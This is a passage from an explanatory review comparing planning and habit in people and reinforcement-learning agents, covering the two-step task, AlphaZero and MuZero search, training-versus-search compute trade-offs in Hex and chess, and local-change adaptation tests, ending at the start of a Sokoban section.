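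The researchers adjusted these parameters until the model made each player's actual moves as probable as possible. The estimated depth is high for a player who regularly finds moves that look poor on the next turn but force a win three turns later, and low for one who takes whatever looks best immediately. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* (2026) used the average estimate from experienced players to build a simulated expert. This expert expanded its tree 636 times per move, reaching a depth of about five moves.

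Depth is estimated from the fitted model, so a player who judges positions better could be mistaken for one who searches further. Van Opheusden and colleagues therefore checked that the model also predicted response times and eye movements. They also found that experts remembered and reconstructed positions more accurately, so more than search had improved.

A rat at a lever meets the same situation hundreds of times, so a stored response eventually serves it well. Labiosa and Hanna left open what would happen in a world too big for stored actions. In four-in-a-row, at least, players keep meeting new positions, so practice improves their planning rather than replacing it.

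Even so, people don't always plan as deeply as they can. In *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* (2025), people solved problems that required looking one to eight steps ahead. A simulated planner with exactly the required depth best matched most people's first attempts at each level. A shallow plan may therefore reflect an easy problem rather than a lack of capacity.

### Doubts about the two-step task

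Much of the evidence on mental load and age comes from the two-step task, whose scores can overstate or understate planning. Feher da Silva and Hare (2018) showed in *A note on the analysis of two-stage task results* that fairly small changes to the design can make a purely model-free agent look like a planner. This could happen if the pink screen gave far more reward than the blue one throughout. A habit learner would settle on A, the symbol that usually leads to pink, and stay with it even after A led to blue without a reward. If it occasionally tried B, which rarely leads to pink, and was rewarded there, it would still go back to A. Both choices would count as signs of planning.

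In *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task* (2020), Feher da Silva and Hare argued that a planner with a wrong model of the task can look partly like a habit learner. Suppose a player only plans, but treats rare routes as flukes and learns less from them. A win after a common route might make the player 20 percentage points more likely to repeat the choice, and a win after a rare route 10 points less likely. Averaged over the two kinds of route, winning raises repetition by 5 points, which the standard analysis counts as model-free learning. Feher da Silva and Hare found evidence that many people misunderstand the task. When people received more detailed instructions, their choices became mostly model-based, with little if any sign of simple model-free learning.

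*Model-Based Planning Deficits in Compulsivity Are Linked to Faulty Neural Representations* (Seow, Benoit and colleagues, 2021) tested 192 people while recording electrical activity from the scalp, and linked weak planning in compulsive people to a poor internal model of the task, which fits the argument. A fixed misunderstanding cannot easily explain Otto and colleagues' results, because the same players changed their behaviour from round to round. But remembering numbers may have made it harder for players to keep track of which route had just occurred, which would also make a planner look more like a habit learner.

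Another objection is that model-free learning is the wrong theory of habit. Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig (2019), in *Habits without values*, proposed that people form habits simply by repeating actions. Each time an agent takes action a in situation s, the strength of that habit grows:

H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + α [ 1 − H(s, a) ]

The strengths of the alternatives shrink toward 0. Unlike Q-learning, this rule has no term for reward. With α at 0.1, twenty presses take a habit from 0 to about 0.88, whether or not they are rewarded. In the model, this is enough to make the agent insensitive to devaluation. A planner therefore also trains its own habits just by acting, much as a network learns by copying a planner's moves.

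Nebe, Kretzschmar and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab*, tested this idea by varying how often people made a response separately from how much it earned. More frequent choices led to stronger habits, which were largely unrelated to the usual value-based measures of habit. De Wit and colleagues also cite studies in which people who planned more in the two-step task adjusted better to devaluation, while their model-free scores did not predict this adjustment. In the phone-app experiment, however, model-free scores were related to how people adjusted. A low w is therefore better evidence of reduced planning than of habit.

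### How far these cases resemble compute

Memory load and time pressure are the closest human equivalents of reducing test-time compute, because they change the resources available for a choice within a single session, while the brain and its training stay nearly the same. But these experiments only reduce capacity, so they cannot show whether people would plan more if they had more capacity than usual. The nearest evidence comes from comparing different people. Schad, Jünger and colleagues (2014), in *Processing speed enhances model-based over model-free reinforcement learning*, found that people with faster mental processing planned more if they also had good working memory. However, such people may differ in other ways, including how well they understand the instructions.

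Age is a much looser equivalent of model size, because an adult has not only a more mature brain than a child but also years more experience, a more detailed picture of the task and better arbitration between habit and planning. Expertise is closer to training compute, and its effect depends on the task. Practice at four-in-a-row deepens search, while practice at matching four symbols to four keys creates a habit that takes over when time is short. In Economides and colleagues' experiment, practice also reduced how much a second task impaired planning, so people could plan better with the same mental capacity.

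## Board-game programs that trade training for search

Researchers can switch off a board-game program's search to measure how well it plays from habit alone. They can also give a trained program a hundred times more search, or train it ten times longer without changing how much it searches. This separates training compute from test-time compute far more cleanly than experiments on people do. People who practise four-in-a-row seem to search more deeply, but researchers cannot switch off that search to test their habits separately.

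### How the search works

Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe Monte Carlo tree search, the method that DeepMind's program AlphaGo Zero used to play Go. The program has a neural network with two outputs. The policy gives each possible move a probability, and the value estimates who will win. The search builds a tree of positions, starting from the one on the board, by running many simulations. Each simulation has three steps:

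1. From the current position, the program repeatedly takes the move with the highest score (explained below) until it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree.
2. The network evaluates the new position once, which gives its value and a probability for each move that could follow.
3. The program adds this value to the running average of every move on the path and raises each move's visit count by one. It reverses the value's sign at each turn, because what is good for one player is bad for the other.

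After the last simulation, the program normally plays the move with the most visits. Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, gives the score of move a in position s as:

Q(s, a) + c P(s, a) √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

Q is the move's average value so far, from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. P is the probability the network gives the move. N(s) is the number of visits to the position, and N(s, a) is the number of visits to the move. The constant c, which Braun set to 1.5, controls how much the search explores. A move scores well if earlier simulations through it went well, or if the network gives it a high probability and the search has hardly tried it.

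Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 0.8 and move B a probability of 0.2. After 16 simulations, A has 12 visits and an average value of 0.1, while B has 4 visits and an average of 0.3. The scores are:

A: 0.1 + 1.5 × 0.8 × 4 / 13 = 0.47

B: 0.3 + 1.5 × 0.2 × 4 / 5 = 0.54

The next simulation therefore explores B. If the averages stayed the same, A would have about 160 visits after 800 simulations and B about 640. The program would play B, although the network alone would have played A. In a real search, the averages keep changing. Braun gives the example of a move that wins a pawn but allows a dangerous reply. Once the search reaches the reply, the move's average falls and later visits go to other moves.

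This is planning, since the program predicts where moves lead and compares the results, but it depends on habit throughout. The network's stored tendencies determine which moves the search tries first, and its stored values substitute for searching beyond the edge of the tree. Unlike MuZero, the program has the exact rules of the game, so it always predicts correctly where a move leads.

### Search trains the network, and the network guides the search

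Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, extended the method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) in a program called AlphaZero. It starts with a random network and plays against itself, running 800 simulations for every move. For each position it records the share of visits that each move received and who eventually won. Training then adjusts the network to reduce the loss

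l = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + k‖θ‖²

Here z is the result of the game and v is the value the network predicted. π(a) is move a's share of the visits, and p(a) is the probability the network gave it. The last term keeps the network's parameters, θ, from growing too large.

In the example, the search gave A and B shares of 0.2 and 0.8, while the network had given them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, so the middle term is 1.33. It falls to its minimum of 0.50 when the network's probabilities match the search's shares. Matching them turns the result of planning into a habit, which is called amortization. The network alone would then play B, so a single pass gives the answer that previously took 800 simulations.

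The new habit also improves the next search. With the same average values, B receives about 92 of the first 100 visits with the retrained network, compared with about 54 with the original. This is also a larger share than B had after 800 simulations with the original network. The program can then spend more of its search on the positions that follow B, where it may find something else for the network to learn.

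After 40 days of training in this loop, AlphaGo Zero's network played nearly as well from habit alone as an older program that used search, and adding search made it much stronger. Silver and colleagues compared the full program with the network alone, which played the most probable move. They used Elo ratings, in which a player rated 200 points higher should win about three games in four. The network alone reached 3,055, close to the 3,144 of AlphaGo Fan, the older program, which had beaten the European champion in 2015. With five seconds of search per move, AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185, more than 2,100 points above its network alone.

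### The exchange rate in Hex

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured how much search a given amount of training can replace. Jones used the AlphaZero method to train about 200 networks to play Hex on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. In Hex, two players take turns placing tokens on a diamond-shaped board, and the first to connect their two sides wins. The smallest network had one layer with a single neuron, and the largest had eight layers of 1,024 neurons. Jones saved 2,800 snapshots during training and rated them by playing 1,024 games between each pair. A rating of 0 stood for perfect play, which the existing program MoHex can achieve on boards up to 9×9. The best of Jones's agents matched MoHex.

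Every agent searched a tree of 64 positions per move during training. Jones then tested snapshots on the 9×9 board with trees of 1 to 512 positions, and worked out which combinations of training and search reached each rating with the least compute. For every tenfold increase in training compute, an agent could reach the same rating with about one-fifteenth of the test-time compute. Since 15 is about 10 to the power of 1.18, the relationship is roughly:

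test-time compute ∝ 1 / (training compute)^1.18

Suppose an agent needs 450 units of compute per move to reach a certain rating, where one unit is the compute for a single pass of its network. With ten times the training, it needs 30 units, and with a hundred times, it needs 2. A thousand times the training would reduce this to 0.13, but the agent has to run its network at least once to choose a move, so it can't use less than 1 unit.

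Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how many moves the agent will play. If the original training took a million units of compute, ten times as much training takes another nine million and saves 420 units per move. The savings make up for the extra training after about 21,400 moves. Jones had expected that gaining strength would take much less compute at test time than in training, because a search has to improve the choice in only one position, while training has to improve choices across all the positions the agent might meet.

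The rate of fifteen to ten comes from one game on one board size, where small networks can learn to play perfectly. Jones varied the size of the networks and the length of training, so "training compute" here combines the two. A larger network needs more compute for each step of search, which offsets some of the compute saved by searching less.

Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, looked at network size separately. They trained AlphaZero agents on Connect Four and on Pentago, a game in which players try to line up five pieces and rotate part of the board after each move. With 300 simulations per move and ample training, strength grew with the number of parameters to the power of about 0.88. By their formula, a network ten times larger than its opponent should score about 88 percent:

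1 / (1 + 10^−0.88) = 0.88

This comparison gave the larger network more compute per move, so Neumann and Gros ran another test on Connect Four in which every agent had the same test-time compute. Larger networks therefore ran fewer simulations, and the smallest networks had up to about a hundred times as many as the largest. Strength rose with size at first, but the largest networks fell below the trend. With larger compute budgets, this drop began at larger network sizes. When compute per move is fixed, giving up some search for a better network is therefore worthwhile, but only up to a point. The test doesn't cover play without search, because Neumann and Gros excluded agents that could run fewer than two simulations per move.

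### Searching while learning

Search also takes time away from learning. In *Think Too Fast Nor Too Slow*, Moerland, Deichler and colleagues (2020) fixed the total time available for planning, acting and training, then varied the number of simulations before each action. They used AlphaGo Zero's method on three simulated control tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, rocking a car up a hill and steering a car to a ball. The best results came with 8 simulations per action for balancing the pole and 32 for each of the other two tasks.

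In the steering task, an agent with 16 simulations per action completed 750 practice runs, one with 32 completed 332, and one with 128 completed only 93. With 16 simulations, the network had plenty of examples but settled too early on a poor way of driving, probably because the search results it copied were unreliable. The network learned slowly with 128 simulations because each example took so long to produce. Moerland and colleagues repeated each setting only three times and kept the other training settings fixed, so the exact numbers may not carry over. The results still help explain why more search can make an agent worse when search and learning share a fixed budget, even if the search uses a perfect model.

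### Chess without search

*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, by Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), tested how much of a strong planner's skill a network can learn. They took 10 million games from the online chess site Lichess and had Stockfish 16, a leading chess program, estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position. At 50 milliseconds per move, a single processor would have needed about 8,864 days. They trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on the resulting 15.3 billion estimates.

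The largest network had 270 million parameters. To choose a move, the program runs the network once for each legal move and plays the one with the highest predicted chance of winning. It never generates a sequence of moves, so outwardly it plays from habit, although a network could look ahead internally. It can't simply have memorised the answers, because almost every game reaches new positions after the common openings, and only 1.33 percent of the 10,000 puzzle positions in one test appeared in the training data.

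Against humans in blitz, a fast form of chess, the program reached a Lichess rating of 2895. Against other programs on Lichess, it reached only 2299. Ruoss and colleagues also ran a tournament among programs with and without search:

| Program | Elo without search | Elo with search |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer with 270 million parameters | 2299 | – |
| AlphaZero | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program based on AlphaZero | 2418 | 2858 |
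| Stockfish 16, with the settings used for the training data | – | 2711 |

The figures for AlphaZero and Leela without search come from their value networks alone, while the figures with search use 400 simulations per move. The transformer was stronger than AlphaZero's network alone, but it was 412 Elo points weaker than the version of Stockfish it had learned from. A player rated that far below an opponent should score about 9 percent of the available points against it.

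Ruoss and colleagues suggest several reasons for the gap between the two Lichess ratings. Humans tend to resign hopeless positions, while programs play on. Ratings from the two groups may also not be comparable, and the transformer makes occasional tactical mistakes that programs may punish more reliably than humans. In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) advise against calling such programs grandmasters, since nobody has tested them in the slow games needed to settle such a claim.

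The transformer did not fully learn how to follow a plan through. In an overwhelming position, many moves look almost certain to win, and the program could switch between different winning plans without finishing the game. Ruoss and colleagues therefore let Stockfish choose the move when the top five moves all looked more than 99 percent certain to win, so the program got a little help from search. The transformer also had no record of earlier positions and could not plan to avoid a draw by repetition. Larger networks played better, with tournament ratings of 2025, 2259 and 2299 for 9, 136 and 270 million parameters. At a fixed number of parameters, however, adding layers beyond about 16 did not help. Ruoss and colleagues could not tell whether scale alone would close the gap to Stockfish.

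Later networks have come closer to the strength of programs that search, while using much less compute. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes a transformer designed around the geometry of the chessboard and trained on games that Leela had played with search. The network has 191 million parameters and reached a rating of 2374 with one pass per move. Ruoss and colleagues' largest network, whose rating of 2299 anchored the scale, used about 56 times as much computation per move. A network better suited to chess can therefore improve habits without more test-time compute.

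Training a network to copy a searching program may not be the best way to teach it to play without search. Miłosz and colleagues point out that such a network learns from positions the searching program reaches, but reaches different ones when it plays alone. A searching program can also safely choose a sharp attack if it can find each difficult follow-up, while a network without search might do better with a simpler move. The researchers trained a released version of the Chessformer network further through self-play without search. Its puzzle accuracy rose from 93.9 to 94.9 percent, and its overall strength stayed the same or improved slightly. A version trained only on puzzles improved more at puzzles but lost about 260 Elo points, so puzzle accuracy is a poor measure of strength in whole games.

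Language models have been much weaker at chess. In Ruoss and colleagues' comparison, GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, which predicted moves from the record of the game, was rated 1755 against other programs. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (April 2026) reported that no known language model had reached competition level by reasoning in words. The rating list it cites has Stockfish at 3652 and Leela at 3444. The best reasoning model it names is OpenAI's o3, which won an exhibition tournament in 2025, so its comparison leaves out the newest models.

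Some designs do not fit neatly into either group. *Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion* (2025) presents DiffuSearch, a network that predicts future moves internally and uses them to choose its current move. It has no separate search that researchers could remove.

### When better habits reduce search

A better-trained network needs less search to reach a given strength. Jones's agents show this in Hex, and *CHSM8* (2026) gives an example from chess. Searching made ChessLFM about 310 Elo points stronger but increased its time per move from 24 to 759 milliseconds. Two networks that used a single pass per move were still 50 to 70 points stronger than ChessLFM with search.

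None of this means that search stops adding strength. Braun trained one chess network with 6.32 million parameters and tested it against Stockfish 13 with different amounts of search:

| Searches per move | Elo | Gain over the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,658 | – |
| 100 | 2,456 | 798 |
| 1,000 | 2,925 | 469 |
| 10,000 | 3,114 | 189 |
| 100,000 | 3,251 | 137 |

Each step brought a smaller gain than the one before, but even the last gain was larger than the uncertainty in the ratings. A stronger network can also make the whole searching program stronger. When Monroe and colleagues replaced an older network in Leela with their own network of similar size, the full program gained more than 100 points. Search stops helping only when the network already plays perfectly, which is possible in 9×9 Hex but far off in chess.

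These programs also don't search less as their habits improve. Labiosa and Hanna's agent could stop planning because a controller determined when to call the planner, but AlphaZero has no such controller. During training it ran 800 simulations per move whether its network was random or stronger than Stockfish, and in matches its thinking time depended on the limits that Silver and colleagues set. Moerland and colleagues suggest letting the program adjust its own search budget, perhaps according to the remaining uncertainty about its plan. Braun increased the budget by hand during training, from 300 to 800 visits per move, so the program searched more as its habits improved.

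## Where planning helps MuZero

AlphaZero is given the rules of its game, but MuZero, a later DeepMind program, learns a model of its environment from experience. This lets it play video games as well as board games, but its search can rely on wrong predictions. Researchers have switched MuZero's search on and off at different stages and tested how it responds when part of its environment changes.

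### A model of what matters for choosing

Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, built MuZero from three learned functions:

- The representation function turns what the agent observes, such as the latest frames of a video game, into a list of numbers called a hidden state.
- The dynamics function takes a hidden state and a possible action, and predicts the immediate reward and the next hidden state.
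- The prediction function takes a hidden state and, like AlphaZero's network, gives a policy and a value. Here the value is the discounted reward to expect from there on.

MuZero applies its representation function to the real observation, then runs a Monte Carlo tree search much like AlphaZero's, but entirely on imagined hidden states. Suppose that in Ms. Pacman the dynamics function predicts 10 points for going left and none for going right, and the prediction function values the resulting states at 200 and 220. With a discount of 0.995, left is worth 10 + 0.995 × 200 = 209 and right is worth 0.995 × 220 = 218.9, so one step of search favours right. Further simulations refine both estimates with values from deeper in the tree.

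To train the functions, MuZero takes a stretch of real play, feeds the actions it actually took into the dynamics function, and compares the predictions with what happened. It adds up the errors for the starting state and the next five steps:

loss = Σ (reward error + value error + policy error)

MuZero uses the same training targets as AlphaZero for the policy and, in board games, for the value. It also trains the predicted reward to match the real one. In video games, it trains the value to match the rewards over the next several steps plus the search's estimate of the rewards after that. As in AlphaZero, an additional term keeps the parameters small.

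This loss doesn't require a hidden state to resemble the screen. Earlier programs often learned to predict future images, but planning pixel by pixel takes too much computation in complex games, and a model trained that way uses much of its capacity on details that don't affect which action to choose. MuZero's model can leave those details out. Hamrick and colleagues later trained versions that also had to predict observations. These usually began to learn sooner, but planning helped them in much the same way.

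Schrittwieser and colleagues gave MuZero 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in video games. MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and did slightly better at Go. It beat the best earlier model-free program in 42 of 57 Atari games.

### Taking search away

These scores do not show whether search mattered more during training or when the agent acted. Hamrick and colleagues tested these two uses separately on eight tasks. Three were video games: Ms. Pacman, Hero (a mine-rescue game) and Minipacman (a simplified maze game). Three were simulated control tasks: swinging up and balancing a double pendulum (Acrobot), making a cheetah run and a humanoid stand. The others were Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, and Go on a 9×9 board.

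During MuZero's training, search can produce the targets that the policy network learns to copy, and it can choose the actions that determine which situations the agent experiences. The most limited version looked only one step ahead to compute its targets and always acted from the policy network. Its median score was 46.7 on a scale where an untrained agent scores 0 and full MuZero scores 100. The table gives the scores of three other versions, all of which acted without search in the final test.

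| Task | Search for gathering data only | Search for targets only | Search for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 27.7 | −0.1 | 32.6 |
| 9×9 Go | 34.5 | 48.8 | 55.5 |
| Humanoid | 86.2 | 77.3 | 87.7 |
| Sokoban | 0.0 | 69.4 | 88.1 |
| Ms. Pacman | 57.7 | 46.0 | 92.5 |
| Cheetah | 75.7 | 88.8 | 94.8 |
| Minipacman | 104.9 | 67.6 | 96.8 |
| Hero | 109.4 | 91.9 | 100.3 |
| Median | 66.7 | 68.5 | 90.3 |

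Most of the improvement over the one-step version therefore came from search during training. The version in the last column was trained like full MuZero but then acted from habit, and it still reached 90.3 because its policy had learned much of what search would have found. Which use of search helped also depended on the task. In Sokoban, an agent that used search only to gather data learned nothing useful, while in Minipacman such an agent did slightly better than full MuZero.

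Hamrick and colleagues also took trained MuZero agents on every task except Go and compared their play with and without search. Search added 7.4 percentage points. This is less than the 9.7 points between the table's last median and full MuZero, but that comparison included Go, where search helped a lot. MuZero won 72 percent of its Go games against Pachi, a program that plays like a strong amateur, when it used search and 40 percent when it didn't. Removing search lowered the score in Acrobot from 620 to 203, but in Ms. Pacman only from about 45,300 to 42,000.

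The experiments do not establish why Acrobot and Go needed search so much more than the other tasks. In Go, a single wrong move can decide the game, and the opponent's replies keep producing positions for which the network has no reliable habit. Acrobot gives no reward until the pendulum is nearly upright, so a slightly flawed policy may earn almost nothing. In the other tasks, the network had apparently learned nearly everything it could have gained from search. Hamrick and colleagues conclude that many popular test environments may not require sophisticated reasoning, even those that seem to, such as Sokoban.

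### Two steps are often enough

MuZero can learn good habits from shallow search. Hamrick and colleagues limited the search tree to one, two, three or five steps during training, kept the number of simulations the same, and tested the resulting policy networks without search. In most tasks, depth made little difference. Two steps gave reasonable results even in Sokoban and Go, although deeper trees still helped there. In Minipacman, deeper trees made the agent worse.

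A two-step search can work because the stored value at the edge of the search tree already summarises later rewards. Each round of training can carry information about a distant reward back to slightly earlier states. Over hundreds of thousands of updates, short searches can therefore replace a long one, provided the task stays the same.

How the tree branched also mattered little. In one version, the search compared different actions only at the first step and then followed the policy network. This made no clear difference except in Go.

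### When more search makes things worse

In Go, giving a trained MuZero more simulations makes it rely more on planning. Schrittwieser and colleagues let MuZero search for up to ten seconds per move, about a hundred times longer than in training, and it matched AlphaZero searching with the true rules. In Atari games, however, extra simulations helped only slightly, and the benefit levelled off at about 100.

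Hamrick and colleagues raised the number of simulations to 625 on the seven tasks other than Go. The median score was 4.7 points lower than with the usual 10 to 50 simulations. Scores rose slightly on Acrobot and Sokoban and fell on Minipacman. One likely reason is that a larger search contains more long sequences of imagined steps, and errors in the model build up over them. If each step were right 98 percent of the time, a five-step sequence would be right about 90 percent of the time and a 25-step sequence only about 60 percent.

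A perfect model only partly solves this problem. When the researchers replaced the learned model with the game itself, larger searches raised the median score by only about 2 points. Ms. Pacman's score more than doubled, but the simulator also exposed information the agent could not normally see, such as when the ghosts would stop being edible.

Replacing the tree search with breadth-first search, which tries every action at one depth before going deeper and doesn't use the policy network, made performance collapse, even with the perfect simulator. Sokoban has five actions, so after five simulations this search has tried each action once and picks the one with the highest stored value. That was far worse than following the policy network. The stored values were reasonable for actions the agent normally took but unreliable for those it avoided, and breadth-first search tried both equally.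 MuZero's planning therefore depends on its habits to keep it away from situations it would misjudge.

This dependence limits how much search helps in unfamiliar environments. In Minipacman experiments by Hamrick and colleagues, planning could make up for a little unfamiliarity but could not replace good values and a good policy. The agents trained on 5, 10 or 100 mazes and were tested on mazes they had never seen. With the learned model, search helped very slightly up to 125 simulations, then scores dropped sharply. With the simulator, search helped more, especially for agents that had trained on few mazes. But their scores levelled off well below those of agents trained directly on the test mazes, and began to fall at 3,125 simulations.

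### A model shaped by the agent's habits

MuZero learns its model from its own games, so it trains mostly on the consequences of actions it already favours. *What Model Does MuZero Learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2024) measured how this affects the model's predictions. The researchers trained 80 agents on three tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, landing a spacecraft and playing the Atari game Breakout. They then ran every possible sequence of four or eight actions from situations the agents had reached, in both the learned model and the real environment, and compared the total rewards.

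An agent's model predicted reward less accurately for sequences of actions the agent was less likely to take. This pattern appeared in all three tasks and seemed to strengthen with training, perhaps because the agents' behaviour became more fixed. In the pole and spacecraft tasks, models from early in training also gave inaccurate evaluations of the agent's later, better behaviour. Search is unlikely to find a better way of acting if the model doesn't predict that it is better.

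To test how this affects planning, He and colleagues removed the policy network's guidance, so that the search treated all actions as equally promising. They also replaced the value estimates at the edge of the tree with random continuations simulated in the model, so the search relied on the model alone. This unguided search had some success in the pole task but failed completely in the other two. Restoring the policy network's guidance steered the simulations toward familiar actions, where the model's predictions were more accurate. Such guidance mainly saves time in AlphaZero, whereas in MuZero it also masks the model's inaccuracies, but it keeps the search close to what the agent would have done without planning.

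Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) report more favourable results in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*. They trained MuZero on two board games, Go and Gomoku (five in a row), and three Atari games, Breakout, Ms. Pacman and Pong. They also trained a decoder to turn MuZero's hidden states back into images of the game. The images became less accurate the further ahead MuZero predicted. In the Atari games, balls and ghosts blurred or vanished. Images of the board games stayed more accurate, probably because those games have simpler observations.

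The search tolerates many of these errors because it averages the values of many imagined positions. For example, if a position is worth 0.5 and four predictions along one line of play are 0.7, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.4, each prediction is wrong but their average is 0.5. Guei and colleagues found that averaging over more steps greatly reduced the value error in Go. In Gomoku, MuZero's search went past the end of the game into positions that could never occur, but the predicted values continued for about ten more steps to reflect who had won.

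Averaging removes errors only when some predictions are too high and others too low. If all four predictions were 0.2 too high, the average would be too. In Pong, averaging barely changed the error, which suggests a consistent bias, though one too small to hurt play. With thousands of simulations, the agents kept improving at Go and Gomoku but got worse at Breakout and Ms. Pacman.

The two studies are fairly consistent. Guei and colleagues mostly followed games the agents had played, where He and colleagues would also expect the model to be most accurate. Guei and colleagues also found larger errors in situations from early in training, which the finished agents no longer visited. Search can average out scattered errors in familiar situations, but this helps little when the agent has rarely tried the best action.

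### Changing one corner of the world

An agent with a good model should be able to adjust its behaviour everywhere after learning that one place has changed. Neuroscientists use this ability to identify planning in animals and people, as in outcome devaluation experiments. *The LoCA Regret* (van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues, 2020) turned the idea into a test of Local Change Adaptation (LoCA) for artificial agents.

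The environment has two end points, the first with a reward of 4 and the second with a reward of 2, so an agent starting between them should usually head for the first. After the agent has learned this, the researchers cut the first reward from 4 to 1 and confine the agent to a zone beside it, where it experiences the smaller reward many times. Then they let it start anywhere again. With a discount of 0.97 and both end points 20 steps away, the first is now worth about 0.54 and the second about 1.09. A planner should switch to the second end point at once, while an agent relying on stored values will still head for the first.

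At regular intervals, van Seijen and colleagues paused the training and recorded f, the share of test runs in which the agent reached the better end point. They added up the shortfall:

regret = Σ (1 − f) × training steps between tests

An agent that failed half its runs for 2,000 steps and then always succeeded would have a regret of 1,000. In a simple grid, an agent with a full model and thorough planning had a regret of 0 even when the researchers made it learn its model ten times more slowly, so the test separates planning from fast learning.

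MuZero's test used Mountain Car, where a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. A run could end at the hilltop or with the car nearly stopped at the bottom of the valley. A model-free learner had a regret of about 7,300 steps. MuZero's best result was about 2,240 steps, so it adjusted much faster, but not immediately as an ideal planner would.

Extending the search from three steps to five helped MuZero learn the task from scratch but did not close the gap after the local change, where its best regret, about 2,460, was no better than before. The car needed 80 to 120 steps to reach an end point, which was beyond the reach of either search, so the choice depended on the stored values at the edge of the tree. When the researchers made the simulations stray further from the agent's usual behaviour, MuZero stopped learning the task properly, as expected from He and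 colleagues' findings.

MuZero searched before its moves throughout the test, so it was planning. But the search relied on values it had stored before the change, which could keep it moving toward the old goal. An agent built to plan can therefore behave much like one acting from habit, so observing that it searches is not enough to distinguish the two.

### Why the agents failed

In *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022) doubted that the size of the regret is a good measure of planning. Even a model-free learner will correct its values once it can move freely again, and how quickly it does so depends on many things besides planning. In their pass-or-fail version of the test, the agent must behave near-optimally from starting points everywhere while its training is still confined to the changed zone.

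Two other well-known programs, PlaNet and DreamerV2, were tested on a simulated arm that had to reach one of two targets, using only images. PlaNet uses its learned model to search for a sequence of actions when it has to act. DreamerV2 uses its model for background planning, training a policy on imagined experience and then acting from that policy. Both learned the original task but failed after the change.

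Wan and colleagues traced such failures to four causes. Two of them appeared in small grid experiments, where agents that had learned the original task equally well behaved very differently after the change:

- Some agents update stored values only for the situations they visit. An agent confined to the changed zone then never corrects its values elsewhere. Wan and colleagues think this partly explains MuZero's result, since it computes its value targets only for situations in its own games.
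- Some models predict several steps ahead on the assumption that the agent will go on behaving as it did in training. Their predictions remain tied to the old route.
- A large memory of past experience still contains the old reward. The model trains on both old and new examples and keeps overestimating the place that has changed.
- With a small memory, or one that the researchers have cleared, the network trains only on the changed zone and forgets the rest of the environment. This is known as catastrophic forgetting.

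An agent that updated the values of randomly chosen situations, including ones it was not visiting, passed the grid test. The planners that failed mostly moved back and forth and collected nothing. They earned less than a model-free learner, which kept going to the goal it had previously favoured and collected a reward of 1.

Changing the memory's size does not solve both problems, because easing one worsens the other. *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues, 2023) instead changes which memories the agent discards. When a new experience arrives and the memory already holds enough examples from nearby situations, the agent deletes the oldest of those examples. Memories of old rewards in the changed zone soon disappear, while memories of other places remain. To judge which situations are near each other, the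 agent first explores at random and learns which ones it can reach from one another in a single action.

With this change, both PlaNet and DreamerV2 passed. The reward at the changed target was now about 1, but DreamerV2 with an ordinary large memory still predicted about 2.5. With a small memory, it predicted the new reward correctly but no longer predicted the other target's reward correctly. In Mountain Car, a simpler agent passed with about 30,000 stored experiences, while the best ordinary version failed with 4.5 million.

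Alver, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and Precup (2024), in *Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, found a faster way for agents to adapt when rewards change. Their agent divides its environment into regions with similar rewards and keeps a partial model of each. In these tests it settled on three models, one for each rewarding place and one for everywhere else. When a reward doesn't fit what it has learned, the agent works out which region has changed, deletes that region's old examples and retrains only that region's model. It then updates its values using all the partial models. PlaNet and Dreamer agents with partial models adapted faster than those with local forgetting, including when rewards were noisy and movement in the changed region became less predictable.

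The researchers tested both repairs on other agents, so it is still unknown whether either would let MuZero itself pass. The division by reward also suits an environment with two rewarding places better than one where rewards are everywhere. But the improvement did not depend on more computation. Keeping three separate models took about three times as much memory and time as the ordinary agent, while a version that shared most of one network still adapted and took about the same as the ordinary agent.

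## A Sokoban network that learned to plan without being built to

MuZero searches before it moves because its designers programmed it to. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) tested whether a network trained only by reward could learn to plan without being given a search procedure or a model of its environment. Other researchers later examined the internal workings of networks of the same design, at many points during training and at the end.

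### Mistakes that cannot be undone

Sokoban is a puzzle played on a grid of walls and floor. In the version Guez and colleagues used, the agent has to push four boxes onto four targets in an eight-by-eight area. It pushes a box by walking into it, but it can't pull a box, push two at once or push one into a wall, so many mistakes are permanent. A box pushed into a corner stays there, and a box at the entrance to a corridor can cut the agent off from everything behind it.

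Finishing a level earns a reward of 10, each box pushed onto a target earns 1, and each step incurs a small penalty. These rewards make it tempting to push the nearest box onto the nearest target straight away, but doing so sometimes makes the level impossible to finish.

The agent trains on 900,000 levels and then faces new ones, so it can't succeed by memorising solutions. Guez and colleagues also made two harder sets. The "medium" set contains levels that a small trained network failed ten times in a row, and the "hard" set contains levels that a larger network failed ten times.

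### Repeating the computation before each move

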